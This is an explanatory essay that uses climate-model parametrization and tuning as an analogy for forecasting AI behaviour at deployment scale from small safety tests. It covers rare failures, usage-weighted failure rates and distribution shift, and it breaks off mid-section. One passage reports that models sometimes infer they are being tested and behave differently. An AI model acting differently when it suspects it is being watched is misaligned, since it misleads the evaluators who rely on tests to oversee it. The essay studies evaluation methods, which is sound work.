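# Predicting AI behaviour at deployment scale from small tests, with climate-model parametrization as the guide

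## What climate models leave out and what AI tests leave out

A climate model calculates how the atmosphere and ocean will behave over decades. It cannot calculate individual clouds, because a cloud is often much smaller than the distance between the model's grid points. Climate scientists therefore use *parametrizations*, formulas that represent the small processes using only quantities the model does compute. They then run the model for a warmer world, where nobody has been able to check those formulas.

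People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release have a similar job. They run a limited set of tests on a language model, a program trained on text to write replies to users. They then have to judge from the results how it will behave across billions of uses, in long tasks and among other AI systems. The tests cover very little of that, so the testers have to assume, often without saying so, that behaviour in the tests carries over.

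The analogy between climate models and AI tests is worth making because climate scientists have spent about six decades predicting with parametrizations and have recorded in detail how the predictions go wrong. However, climate modellers and AI evaluators publish in separate literatures, and no established method of AI testing is based on the analogy.

### The grid and what falls through it

The standard climate model is the general circulation model, or GCM, which divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature, wind and humidity. The laws of fluid motion and energy give the rate at which each number changes, so the computer can move the whole grid forward by a short time step, and repeat this until it has simulated a century or longer. Syukuro Manabe did pioneering work with grid points about 500 km apart. *Are General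 Circulation Models Obsolete?* (Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues, 2022) gives the spacing in a typical model today as about 50 km or less. Such a grid may have 20 million points and needs 3 million steps to cover a hundred years, or one step for every 17 or 18 minutes of simulated time. Many working models are coarser. *Optimizing climate models with process knowledge, resolution, and artificial intelligence* (Schneider, Leung and Wills, 2024) gives an average atmospheric spacing of 100–200 km for CMIP6, an international comparison of models from the late 2010s.

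A cumulus cloud, the puffy kind that forms on warm afternoons, is typically less than a kilometre across. Hundreds can fit inside one 50 km cell, but the model stores only one temperature and one humidity at each height for the whole cell. The planet's energy balance depends on these clouds because they reflect sunlight back to space, trap heat rising from below and carry warmth and moisture upward.

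Balaji and colleagues write the whole calculation as one equation:

∂x/∂t = R(x) + U(x) + P(x) + F

Here x is the state of the atmosphere and ocean, and the left-hand side is its rate of change. R(x) covers the *resolved* motions, which are large enough for the grid to capture, and U(x) covers the *unresolved* motions inside the grid cells. P(x) covers other physical processes, such as the condensation of water and the passage of sunlight through the air. F is the *forcing*, which covers influences from outside the model, including volcanoes, changes in the sun and human emissions of carbon dioxide.

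U is difficult to calculate because its true value depends on what the air is doing inside each cell, which the model does not track. A *closure* is an assumption that lets modellers write U in terms of the coarse quantities they do have. Every term in the equation then refers to something the computer holds, so the computer can solve it. The resulting working formula, called the parametrization, contains adjustable numbers, such as the rate at which a rising cloud mixes with the drier air around it.

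A formula like this may not work everywhere. A *regime* is a range of conditions in which the same processes dominate and the same formula holds. Scattered cumulus is one regime, and the sheets of low stratocumulus that cover thousands of kilometres of ocean are another. In some simulations, those sheets break up once carbon dioxide rises far enough.

A finer grid would leave less out, but halving the horizontal spacing takes about eight times as much computation, because it quadruples the number of columns and requires a shorter time step. Going from 50 km to 500 m, which would only begin to capture cumulus, takes roughly a million times as much, even without adding vertical levels. Balaji and colleagues want a GCM to complete a hundred runs of a hundred simulated years each in about a hundred days, since scientists need many runs to explore the uncertainties. For similar reasons, Schneider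 and colleagues put the practical limit at present near 10 km, and they add that even kilometre-scale models leave shallow clouds unresolved. Turbulence passes energy continuously from the largest eddies down to the molecular scale, so there is no natural division between resolved and unresolved processes, and where the line falls depends on the available computing power.

Climate modelling also differs from weather forecasting in what counts as a right answer. A forecaster wants to predict actual events, such as rain on Thursday, while a climate scientist wants statistics, such as the average summer temperature or how often a day's rain exceeds some threshold. A model that forecasts weather well will not necessarily predict climate well. Fresh observations correct a weather model at the start of each forecast, but a climate model runs without these corrections, so tiny errors in its energy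 budget accumulate over some ten million steps. The same is true of machine-learning systems, which are already changing daily forecasts. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that running them for longer will not be enough to predict climate.

The remaining errors are large. According to Schneider and colleagues' figures, doubling carbon dioxide changes the planet's energy flow by about 4 watts per square metre, while models' errors in the flows at the top of the atmosphere are typically roughly 10. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because an error that stays constant drops out when one subtracts today's simulated climate from a future one, but nobody can check in advance whether the error will stay constant. The models' estimates of when warming will pass 2 °C also differ by several decades.

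### What an AI evaluation measures

An AI evaluation measures a particular behaviour, such as whether a model will explain how to make chlorine gas. The evaluator collects prompts that might bring the behaviour out, runs the model on each one, and grades the replies by hand, with a program or with another language model. The result is usually the share of attempts that failed. Some tests consist of single questions, while others give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it work through many steps on its own. A model working this way is called an *agent*.

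*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. ChatGPT alone received about 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of a study of its users. A test of a thousand prompts is equivalent to about a thirtieth of a second of that traffic. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026.

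Like a climate scientist, the evaluator wants to predict statistics. A useful forecast estimates how often conversations of a given kind will go wrong once the model is deployed. Nobody expects it to predict which conversations will go wrong or when.

### Number, context and interaction

Three gaps separate a test result from such a forecast. Running many more prompts would close the gap in number, and running prompts that match real use would close the gap in context. Doing both would still leave the gap in interaction, because models and people affect one another in deployment, and a test of one model on its own leaves that out.

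Small tests can miss rare failures because they use far fewer messages than deployment does. If a model fails once in a million messages, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the failure 99.9% of the time, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it will happen about 2,500 times daily. Even if 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence, or 7.5 million failures a day at that volume.

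Jones and colleagues isolate this gap by assuming that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same source. They also point out that for some dangers a single failure can be catastrophic, so a low average failure rate is little reassurance. They can approach the problem because language models choose their words partly at random, which gives any fixed query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. This probability can be very small without being zero, so a prompt that the model refuses on the first try may produce harmful instructions on the five-hundredth.

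Adding more prompts to a test does not help if they are the wrong prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes three problems with the usual test suites. They may be too narrow to cover the uses that cause trouble. Many of their prompts were written or selected because they were likely to make the model fail, so they give a distorted sample of possible inputs. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. To address these problems, the team replays real past conversations with the unreleased model.

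Tests made up mainly of code and invented dramas cover only a small part of what consumers use AI models for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study that the United Nations University summarised, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80%. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. The sample covers consumer accounts only, and business customers may well use the models quite differently.

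*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that real deployments, like tests, contain plenty of bizarre set-ups. Some come from common prompting tricks, and others from choices and bugs in the scaffolding, the software that wraps a model and feeds it instructions and tools. If that is right, a test that looks contrived may still be relevant. But an evaluator would also need to know how often each kind of set-up occurs in real use, which a contrived test can't measure.

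Missing interactions between agents are harder to notice, because every answer in a test may be accurate. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. When 2 of 10 had shared it, the agent did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Someone who had measured only small groups and assumed that only the fraction mattered would badly mispredict how posts spread through a large network.

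Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents which are provably safe on their own can still produce unsafe behaviour when grouped together, but their result does not show how often this happens. Interaction can also help. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports that, across more than 10,000 simulated groups of agents, the same mechanisms improved factual decisions in some settings and amplified political biases in others.

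### How far the correspondence goes

| In a climate model | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Grid cell | Test setting: one kind of prompt or task that the evaluator runs |
| Subgrid process, such as a cumulus cloud | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Parametrization | Rule for getting from test results to behaviour in deployment |
| Forcing, such as carbon dioxide emissions | Change in how people use the system |
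| Regime | Range of uses over which that rule holds |

The comparison in the first row needs a caveat, because a climate model's grid cells cover the whole globe, while AI tests cover only scattered parts of a range of possible uses that nobody has mapped. A climate modeller therefore knows where the model leaves out clouds, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure how far an untested prompt is from the nearest tested one. The resolved part of a climate model is also based on known laws of physics, and evaluators have no comparable equation for predicting what a language model will do next.

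An AI evaluator may care about a single odd reply, whereas one odd cloud hardly matters in a cloud parametrization, which mostly has to get the combined effect of many clouds right.

The row on forcing partly fits, because use changes after release. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of ChatGPT use to more than 70%, so a test suite built around the earlier mix would soon have stopped matching actual use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks tried is a running total, which can only rise, so the message figure is better evidence of change. But a climate modeller treats emissions as an outside input, whereas some of the change in use presumably comes from the AI system itself, since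 people who get good answers come back with new requests. That part of the change belongs under interaction as much as under forcing.

In a few ways, the AI evaluator has the easier task. Baumann and Starnini note that researchers can query one model as often as needed and change a single detail at a time, to a degree that isn't possible in experiments on people. They add that putting an agent into a population does not change how it answers a given prompt, whereas people may act differently in a laboratory than outside it. This holds only if the prompt stays the same, and wording that reveals a test makes it a different prompt. Evaluators can also check their predictions sooner. OpenAI's researchers could compare their forecasts with real traffic after each release, while a climate scientist must wait decades to check a prediction for the 2070s.

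## Writing a formula for the unresolved part

In the model equation of Balaji and colleagues, ∂x/∂t = R(x) + U(x) + P(x) + F, a computer can evaluate the resolved motion R and the forcing F as they stand. The unresolved motion U and the other physical processes P depend on detail inside the cells that the model does not store. Modellers lump these two together as "the physics" and replace them with a sum of formulas:

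U(x) + P(x) = Σₚ M(x, λₚ)

Each M is one parametrization. The label p identifies the process it represents, such as thunderstorms, shallow clouds or turbulence near the ground, and λₚ stands for the adjustable numbers in its formula. The only other input is x, the coarse state that the model already has. A good formula of this kind may not exist, because two cells with identical averages can contain quite different clouds, and M has to return the same answer for both.

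Tuning can improve poor values of λ, but if the form of M is wrong, the model has a structural error and no values will fit the observations.

In *CLUBB-SILHS*, the manual for a cloud scheme, Larson (2019) averages the equations of motion over a grid box to find which terms the averaging leaves undetermined. M must supply at least those terms. Some are fluxes, the rates at which small up-and-down motions carry heat, moisture and momentum from one height to another. Calculating the rest requires the distribution of conditions inside the box, because many cloud processes are non-linear. For a non-linear process f, the average of f(x) over the box differs from f applied to the average x, so a model that applies f to box averages gets the wrong answer.

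### Cloud cover from humidity

Cloud cover, the fraction C of a cell that cloud occupies, shows the problem with simple numbers. Air forms cloud when its relative humidity (RH), the water vapour it holds as a fraction of the most it can hold, reaches 1, or 100%. A standard formula, which goes back to Sundqvist and colleagues in 1989, estimates C from the average humidity of the cell:

C = 1 − √((1 − RH)/(1 − RHc))

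RHc is the critical humidity below which the formula gives no cloud. If RHc is 0.8 and a cell's average humidity is 0.9, the fraction under the root is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, its square root is about 0.71, and C is about 0.29. At a humidity of 0.95, half the cell is cloudy, and at 1, all of it is.

Two cells can both average 90% relative humidity but have different amounts of cloud. In one, the air is at 90% everywhere, so none of it is saturated and there is no cloud. In the other, half the air is at 80% and half at 100%, so half the cell is cloudy. The formula gives a cloud fraction of 0.29 for both, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

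It is right for a particular arrangement in between, and a little algebra shows which. Suppose the temperature is the same throughout the cell, and that total water (vapour plus cloud droplets), as a fraction of what the air can hold as vapour, is spread evenly over a range that reaches a distance δ either side of its average. Cloud fills the part of the cell where the total exceeds 1. The vapour there stays at 1, because the excess condenses into droplets. Averaging the vapour over a partly cloudy cell then gives

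RH = 1 − δ(1 − C)²

and solving for C gives Sundqvist's formula, with δ = 1 − RHc. In the example, total water runs from about 0.72 to 1.12, and the top 29% of that range lies above saturation. So a threshold of 0.8 amounts to an assumption that water always varies by 20% of saturation either side of the average. This is the closure. The modeller doesn't know how uneven the air in the cell is, and the formula supplies a fixed answer.

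In real air, humidity alone does not determine the amount of cloud. *Deep Learning Based Cloud Cover Parameterization for ICON* (2021), a study of the cloud scheme in a German climate model, cites observations at 80% humidity, roughly two to three kilometres up, in which almost any amount of cloud was about equally likely. There also does not seem to be a clear critical humidity.

Beucler, Grundner and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value*, measured how much this matters. They took global simulations with a grid spacing of about 2.5 km, averaged them onto cells about 80 km wide, and tried to predict each large cell's cloud cover from its averages. The ICON version of Sundqvist's formula lets the critical humidity vary with height and has eight adjustable numbers, four for land and four for sea. Even after the team retuned these numbers to the simulations, the formula's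 typical error was as large as 25%. A neural network with 9,345 adjustable numbers had an error of 8.5%.

The network received no data from inside the cells either, so the coarse state must have held useful information that the old formula did not use. Some of it was temperature, since a linear formula using temperature and humidity beat Sundqvist's. Another part was the change of humidity with height, which helped the networks reproduce the sheets of low cloud off California, Peru and Namibia. Beucler and colleagues condensed what the networks had learned into an equation with ten adjustable numbers that performs about as well. A similar equation in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) has no critical humidity.

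These error figures measure agreement with a finer simulation, whose 2.5 km grid still misses small cumulus. The simulations also covered only about two months of the present climate. Within those limits, the comparison illustrates how structural error can arise when a formula leaves out a coarse quantity that the modeller already had.

### Rising plumes

A cloud-cover formula describes a cell at one moment. A convection scheme has to calculate, in several steps, what the clouds do to the surrounding air. The first such scheme in a general circulation model, which Manabe and Wetherald published in 1967, was crude. According to *Cumulus Parameterization* (2016), a history of the subject, it mixed neighbouring layers of saturated air whenever they became unstable. Many later schemes descend from a theory that Akio Arakawa and Wayne Schubert set out in *Interaction of a Cumulus Cloud Ensemble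 with the Large-Scale Environment* (1973) and published in a journal in 1974.

Arakawa and Schubert start from a patch of sky large enough to contain many cumulus clouds but small compared with a weather system. They treat each cloud as a plume, a column of rising air. The plume's strength is its *mass flux*, which *A new modelling framework for statistical cumulus dynamics* (2011) writes as M = ρσw, where ρ is the density of the air, σ is the fraction of the area that the plume covers and w is its upward speed. (This M is a flow of air, not the M used earlier for a whole parametrization.) If the air has a density of 1 kg per cubic metre and plumes cover 3% of the area and rise at 2 metres a second, they lift an average of 0.06 kg of air per second through each square metre of the patch. The model needs the temperature of the air between the clouds but does not store it separately. Arakawa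 and Schubert assume that plumes cover only a small fraction of the area, so this temperature is nearly the same as the patch's average temperature.

As a plume rises, it draws in drier air from its surroundings, a process called *entrainment*. In Arakawa and Schubert's scheme, a plume's mass flux grows by a constant fraction per metre, and so exponentially with height. At an entrainment rate of 0.1 per kilometre, a plume that has climbed 5 km is about 39% outside air. At 1 per kilometre, it is 63% outside air after climbing 1 km. This dilution reduces the plume's buoyancy, and when none is left the plume stops and releases its moist air into the surroundings. Narrow clouds have a higher entrainment rate than wide ones, so they stop lower down. Arakawa and Schubert can therefore sort all the clouds in the patch by entrainment rate alone.

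Condensation releases heat inside the cloud, but most of that heat goes into keeping the plume buoyant. The air outside warms mainly because it sinks between the clouds to make up for the air that rises in them. The increasing pressure warms the air as it sinks and lowers its relative humidity. So a modeller who knows the mass flux at each height and how much air the plumes spill out can work out the heating and drying of the whole cell.

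All this describes what one plume of a given type does. It does not tell the modeller how much convection there is, and Arakawa and Schubert regarded this as the real conceptual difficulty. Their answer uses a quantity they call the *cloud work function*, A, which is the energy that buoyancy would give to a cloud of a given type for each unit of air entering at its base. A depends only on the temperature and moisture of the air at each height, and the model has both. Processes on the large scale, such as evaporation from the sea and the cooling of the upper air by radiation, raise A. The clouds themselves lower it, by warming and drying the air around them. With a single type of cloud, the balance is

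dA/dt = F_A − kM

where F_A is the rate at which the large-scale processes raise A, and k is the amount by which each unit of mass flux lowers it. The *quasi-equilibrium* closure is the assumption that clouds use up the energy about as fast as the large scale supplies it. The left-hand side is then close to zero, and M = F_A/k. With many types of cloud, the sinking air around one type also weakens the others, so the modeller has a set of simultaneous equations to solve, but the principle is the same.

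Later schemes often use a simpler version. *A simple model for the emergence of relaxation-oscillator convection* (2023) describes one in which the mass flux at cloud base is proportional to CAPE/τ. CAPE, or convective available potential energy, measures the energy a parcel of air can gain by rising, and τ is an adjustment time, here two hours. Suppose convection removes CAPE at exactly the rate CAPE/τ while the weather adds 100 joules per kilogram every hour. CAPE then settles at 200 joules per kilogram. If the weather stopped adding CAPE, convection would remove about 63% of it in the first two hours.

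The same paper notes that in this scheme, more CAPE means more convection at any given moment. But a separate steady-state calculation, based on the atmosphere's entropy budget, makes the mass flux inversely proportional to CAPE. Both calculations rest on quasi-equilibrium reasoning, so the principle does not lead to one obvious formula.

### What the convection scheme takes for granted

The scheme needs a separation of scales. Each cell must contain enough clouds to give a useful average, and the weather around them must be much larger than any one cloud. The clouds must also adjust quickly, using up energy within hours while the weather changes over days. Finally, the scheme treats each column of air separately. Convection in a column depends on the column's present state and how the large-scale flow is changing it, so a storm in a neighbouring column or from the day before matters only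 through its effect on the stored averages.

Arakawa and Schubert saw no reason in advance why large-scale conditions should always determine the clouds, and they called quasi-equilibrium "an assumption on parameterizability". If the clouds are not in balance with the large-scale conditions, no formula that uses only those conditions can give a unique answer.

They offered observations in support, but Mapes (1997) argued that these would have come out much the same whatever determined the convection. Heating by deep clouds drives large-scale motion, so the two will be correlated even if the large scale does not control the clouds. Calling the motion "forcing" therefore assumes the conclusion. Mapes also considered the division between clouds and large scale artificial, since the heating in a group of storms produces motion on every scale at once. Mapes's objection to the evidence is serious,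 but it does not show that the closure gives bad predictions. Modellers kept using the closure and worked mostly on the entrainment rate, which strongly affects how much a model warms when greenhouse gases increase. According to Schneider and colleagues, fifty years of effort have not produced a universal formula for entrainment. They also warn that as grids become finer, cells will contain too few clouds for the equilibrium assumption to hold.

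### The evaluator's formula

An evaluator also needs to get from quantities that are available to behaviour that no test has covered. The natural formula is a weighted average:

deployment failure rate = sum over contexts of (share of use × failure probability)

A context is a kind of use, such as short chats or long tasks. Tests give the failure probability in each context, and usage records give each context's share of use.

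The idea comes from software engineering, where it is decades old. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* for bringing it to AI. In the textbook version, an engineer marks every possible input 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it does not, multiplies each mark by the probability that a user sends that input, and adds up the results. Engineers call the set of input probabilities the *operational profile*. Nobody can list every possible input to a language model, so an evaluator has to group them into contexts. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, each context gets a probability of failure instead of a 1 or 0.

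Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of short chats and 5% of long tasks.

| Mix of uses | Failures from short chats | Failures from long tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% short, 5% long | 0.095% | 0.25% | 0.345% |
| 60% short, 40% long | 0.06% | 2.0% | 2.06% |

The overall failure rate is six times higher in the second row, although the model is the same. Even in the first row, nearly three-quarters of the failures come from long tasks, which make up a twentieth of the use.

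The difference grows over repeated use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through 200 uses without one is about even for someone with the first mix and under 2% for someone with the second. This is why Zhao argues that a model has no single reliability, only a reliability for particular users.

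Counting faults without these weights can badly mislead. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

The weights also make it possible to use tests that weren't designed to resemble real use. A suite with equal numbers of short chats and long tasks would show a raw failure rate of 2.55%, more than seven times the correct figure for the 95/5 mix. But an evaluator who records the two kinds separately can apply the real shares and get the correct 0.345%. Evaluators can even test the difficult cases far more often than they occur, to measure the failures better, and correct for it afterwards. Both corrections require knowing how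 often each kind of case occurs in real use.

### Choosing the contexts

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends drawing the contexts so that the cases within each one are about equally difficult, and estimating each context's share of use from a log. A short log leaves these shares uncertain, so the method gives a range for each, which narrows as the log grows. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations the best available usage data. But that study sorts conversations by topic, and a topic such as writing includes tasks of very different difficulty, from a two-line birthday message to a whole novel.

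If a context mixes easy and difficult cases, the evaluator has the problem of the half-cloudy cell again. Suppose the 5% rate for long tasks is an average of 1% on routine tasks and 9% on difficult ones, in equal numbers. The 5% figure is right only while that balance holds. If long tasks grow from 5% to 40% of use and all the growth is in difficult ones, routine long tasks make up 2.5% of use and difficult ones 37.5%. The overall rate is then about 3.5% instead of 2.06%. The evaluator couldn't detect this from the usage share of long tasks, which doesn't distinguish routine tasks from difficult ones.

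Splitting the contexts more finely helps, but it requires more tests, much as a finer grid requires more computing time. If 1,000 tests are spread evenly over 100 contexts, each context gets ten, and a context with no failures in ten tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### When the failure probabilities move

Reweighting works only while the failure probabilities within each context stay fixed. This assumption is the evaluator's closure. Like quasi-equilibrium in a convection scheme, it allows the formula to be calculated from available quantities. The test results alone can't show whether the assumption will hold after release.

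*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from ordinary machine learning. It estimates how well a program would predict which customers were about to leave a company. When the mix of customers changed, reweighting the old results gave an accurate estimate. In another scenario, a database fault recorded many active customers as having no activity. Their records looked the same as those of genuinely inactive customers, who are much more likely to leave, so reweighting treated the two groups alike and the estimate was far off.

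*Available Guardrails* (2026) finds a similar divide in a system that answers requests only when it is confident enough. When the share of requests outside its competence rose to 30%, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75%. Reweighting with the exact new shares restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. If the right answers change while the mix of inputs stays the same, the old weights are still correct, so reweighting has no effect and only freshly labelled examples help.

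There is some evidence from language models. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) took scores on a set of mathematics problems and predicted scores on two altered versions, using a standard correction for differences that the evaluator can observe. One version changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other required different reasoning. The predictions were too high for both versions, which is the dangerous direction of error in a safety forecast, and the error was larger when the reasoning had changed.

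The formula also makes a version of the single-column assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a fresh session and that its outcome does not depend on earlier ones. They state that long conversations and agents with memory or tools violate this. An evaluator can partly address the problem by counting a whole task, from the first message to the last, as one unit, so that a mistake in step three that ruins step thirty counts as one failure. This does not help when one task affects the next. An agent that reacts to other agents also has no single failure probability to put in the formula, because the probability varies with what the others have done.

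### Formulas without conservation laws

A climate parametrization must satisfy well-established conservation laws. A convection scheme may move water from the lower air to the upper air or drop it as rain, but it must conserve the total amount of water, and it must also conserve energy. Schneider and colleagues say the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere must close to the last digit the computer carries. These laws rule out many wrong answers, including in climates that nobody has observed, but they do not determine how much cloud there is.

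No known quantity plays this part in the behaviour of a language model. If training halves the failures in short chats, failures in long tasks could rise, fall or stay the same. The shares of use must sum to 1 and each failure probability must lie between 0 and 1, but these rules of arithmetic hold for any system.

Climate modellers can also often go back to the small-scale equations. *Earth System Modeling 2.0* (Schneider, Lan and colleagues, 2017) divides the uncertain numbers in climate models into computable and non-computable ones. An entrainment rate is computable because a modeller can, in principle, obtain it from a large-eddy simulation, which calculates turbulent motion in a small area on a grid with points about 10 metres apart. The numbers that describe how an ecosystem stores carbon are not computable at present because nobody knows the governing equations. Modellers have to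 estimate these numbers from observations.

AI behaviour is closer to the ecosystem, because nobody has an equation for it that could be averaged over many conversations, as Arakawa and Schubert averaged the budgets of heat and water over many clouds. Nobody has equations for the person's half of each conversation either. The small scale is still more accessible than a cloud in one sense, because the developer knows all the arithmetic inside a language model and can run it as often as the budget allows.

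Known equations can make the results of a small test useful far beyond the conditions it covered. In the summer of 1968, researchers measured turbulence over a field of wheat stubble in Kansas. Schneider and colleagues recount how climate models came to use the results for the lowest hundred metres or so of air over most of the globe. Theorists had already worked out from the equations of motion which combinations of wind, heat and height should matter, so the field measurements only had to determine the shape of a few curves. An evaluator who has measured failures in short chats has no such theory for predicting failures in long tasks, and has to test long tasks too.

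## Tuning the formula and testing it on another climate

The wheat-field measurements in Kansas determined the shape of a few curves. Most adjustable numbers in a climate model have no such experiment behind them, and no instrument can measure some of them, such as an average entrainment rate for all the clouds in a cell. Modellers choose these numbers by *tuning*, which means changing them until the model agrees with selected observations. For decades they seldom published how they did it. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) suggests that tuning looked more like tinkering than science, and that some modellers may have feared that describing it would help people who dispute climate projections.

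### From a single column to the whole planet

Modellers first fit one parametrization at a time. They run a single vertical column of the climate model under the conditions of a particular place and day, and compare its clouds with field measurements or with a large-eddy simulation of the same case. Balaji and colleagues describe the HighTune project, whose test cases include fair-weather cumulus over land and trade-wind clouds over the sea.

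In the second stage, modellers join the atmosphere to the ocean, land and ice and adjust some of the numbers again, mainly to match the planet's energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. Averaged over the globe, the Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and sends almost all of it back to space as reflected light and infrared radiation. The remainder, about 0.5 watts, mostly warms the ocean. A change of 1 watt in a model's balance typically shifts its average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by a net 20 watts or so, so a 5% error in their effect is enough to cause such a shift. Observations of that effect are uncertain by several watts.

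Modellers often adjust the speed at which ice crystals fall. Making them fall faster reduces ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more infrared radiation. The modeller looks for a speed at which both flows come close to the observed 240 watts. Most centres do this with the atmosphere and land alone, using observed sea temperatures, and then check the result in the full model. Mauritsen explains in *Some kind of introduction to CMIP*, a lecture on the international model comparisons, that they do this because the deep ocean takes thousands of years to settle and few groups can repeat a run that long.

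Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014. Twenty-two reported adjusting parameters to get properties such as the energy balance right, and 70% rated the net energy flow at the top of the atmosphere as a decisive target. They most often adjusted cloud parameters, especially those in the formulas for droplets and ice crystals, which 65% of the centres adjusted frequently.

These targets use very little of what satellites and weather stations record. Schneider and colleagues complained in 2017 that tuning typically used a minute fraction of the observations, mostly averages over large regions and several years. Each manual adjustment needs a new model run, so modellers can try only a few. Many different combinations of clouds can also produce the same global average.

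### Right totals from wrong parts

Suppose a model's low clouds reflect 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight and its high clouds trap 3 watts per square metre too much heat. The total is correct, so a modeller who checks only the total will leave both errors in place. These *compensating errors* cancel in today's climate because the modeller tuned the model to match that climate. They will no longer cancel if warming changes the low clouds more than the high ones.

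Whether this matters depends on which numbers the modeller has adjusted to offset each other. In *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), Mauritsen and colleagues tuned a German model in three plausible ways. Its *climate sensitivity*, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, changed less than they had expected.

In *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) started from CM3, a model developed at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States, and built two alternative versions by changing uncertain cloud parameters. All three versions matched the observed energy balance, and their climates for 1981–2000 were nearly indistinguishable. But over the twentieth century, the original warmed by 0.22 °C, one alternative by 0.57 °C, and the other hardly at all. The observed warming was 0.53–0.59 °C.

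The versions differed in how strongly air pollution cooled them. Small particles, or *aerosols*, make clouds brighter and longer-lasting, and this cooling offsets part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Its strength varied by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre between the versions. Hourdin and colleagues give a rough formula that shows why this was enough:

warming ≈ F/r

F is the change in forcing, in watts per square metre. The number r is the extra energy the planet loses to space or sends into the deep ocean for each degree of warming, and it averages about 2 in climate models. A difference of 1.2 watts per square metre in F therefore changes the warming by about 0.6 °C, close to the gap between the warmest and coldest versions.

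The version that warmed by 0.57 °C matched the temperature record best, but its description of rain was worse. To get that warming, the team had to make cloud droplets turn into rain at a smaller size than observations support.

The same formula shows how such a trade could affect a forecast. Suppose two models have warmed equally so far, but one combines stronger aerosol cooling with a smaller r, which makes it more sensitive. Greenhouse gases then add another 3 watts while the aerosols stay constant.

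| | Less sensitive model | More sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing so far (W/m²) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| r (W/m² per °C) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Warming so far | 0.85 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Warming after 3 W/m² more | 2.35 °C | 2.87 °C |

We can't tell these two models apart using the historical record, although their forecasts differ by half a degree. There is some evidence of the same trade-off in real models. Hourdin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Kiehl, who found that the more sensitive models in one collection tended to have smaller total forcing, so their simulated warming agreed better than expected. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models, and other explanations are possible.

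Modellers disagree about whether to tune to twentieth-century warming. In the 2014 survey, 35% rated it very important or decisive, while 30% would not consider it during development. Keeping the warming record out of tuning is difficult because every modeller already knows it. A group can tune to it just by leaving a sensitive parameter unchanged once the match looks good. Mauritsen and Roeckner's *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century warming* (2015) reports deliberately tuning their model's sensitivity to about 3 °C. The model's match to the record therefore can't count as a successful prediction.

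### Tuning as a source of error and as a way to learn

One response is to distrust tuning altogether. *A caveat note on tuning in the development of coupled climate models* concludes from experiments with a simple climate model that tuning brings a model no closer to the true physics and does not significantly improve its projections. Tuning also makes later repairs harder, because it artificially balances errors against each other, and correcting only one of them lowers the model's scores. Hourdin and colleagues report the same problem in full-scale models, where a better formula often makes some results worse at first.

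The note favours *flux correction*, in which modellers add fixed amounts of heat or water at the sea surface to keep the model close to the observed climate. This also hides errors, but anyone can see how large the correction is. The experiments are a pilot study, and the preference for flux correction is more doubtful than the experiments, because a correction that suits today's ocean may not suit a warmer one.

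Balaji and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They call tuning the way modellers learn how the parts of the climate affect one another. By changing one number and watching the oceans respond, a modeller learns something they could not have learned from any single component. In one case, the full model had a higher climate sensitivity than its developers had expected from working on the components. But they accept that modellers can tune a model to the right result for the wrong reasons.

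I think the two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concern different uses of the same work.

A good match after tuning is weak evidence that a model is right, but if no amount of tuning can produce a match, that is good evidence that something in the model is wrong.

### Ruling out values instead of choosing the best

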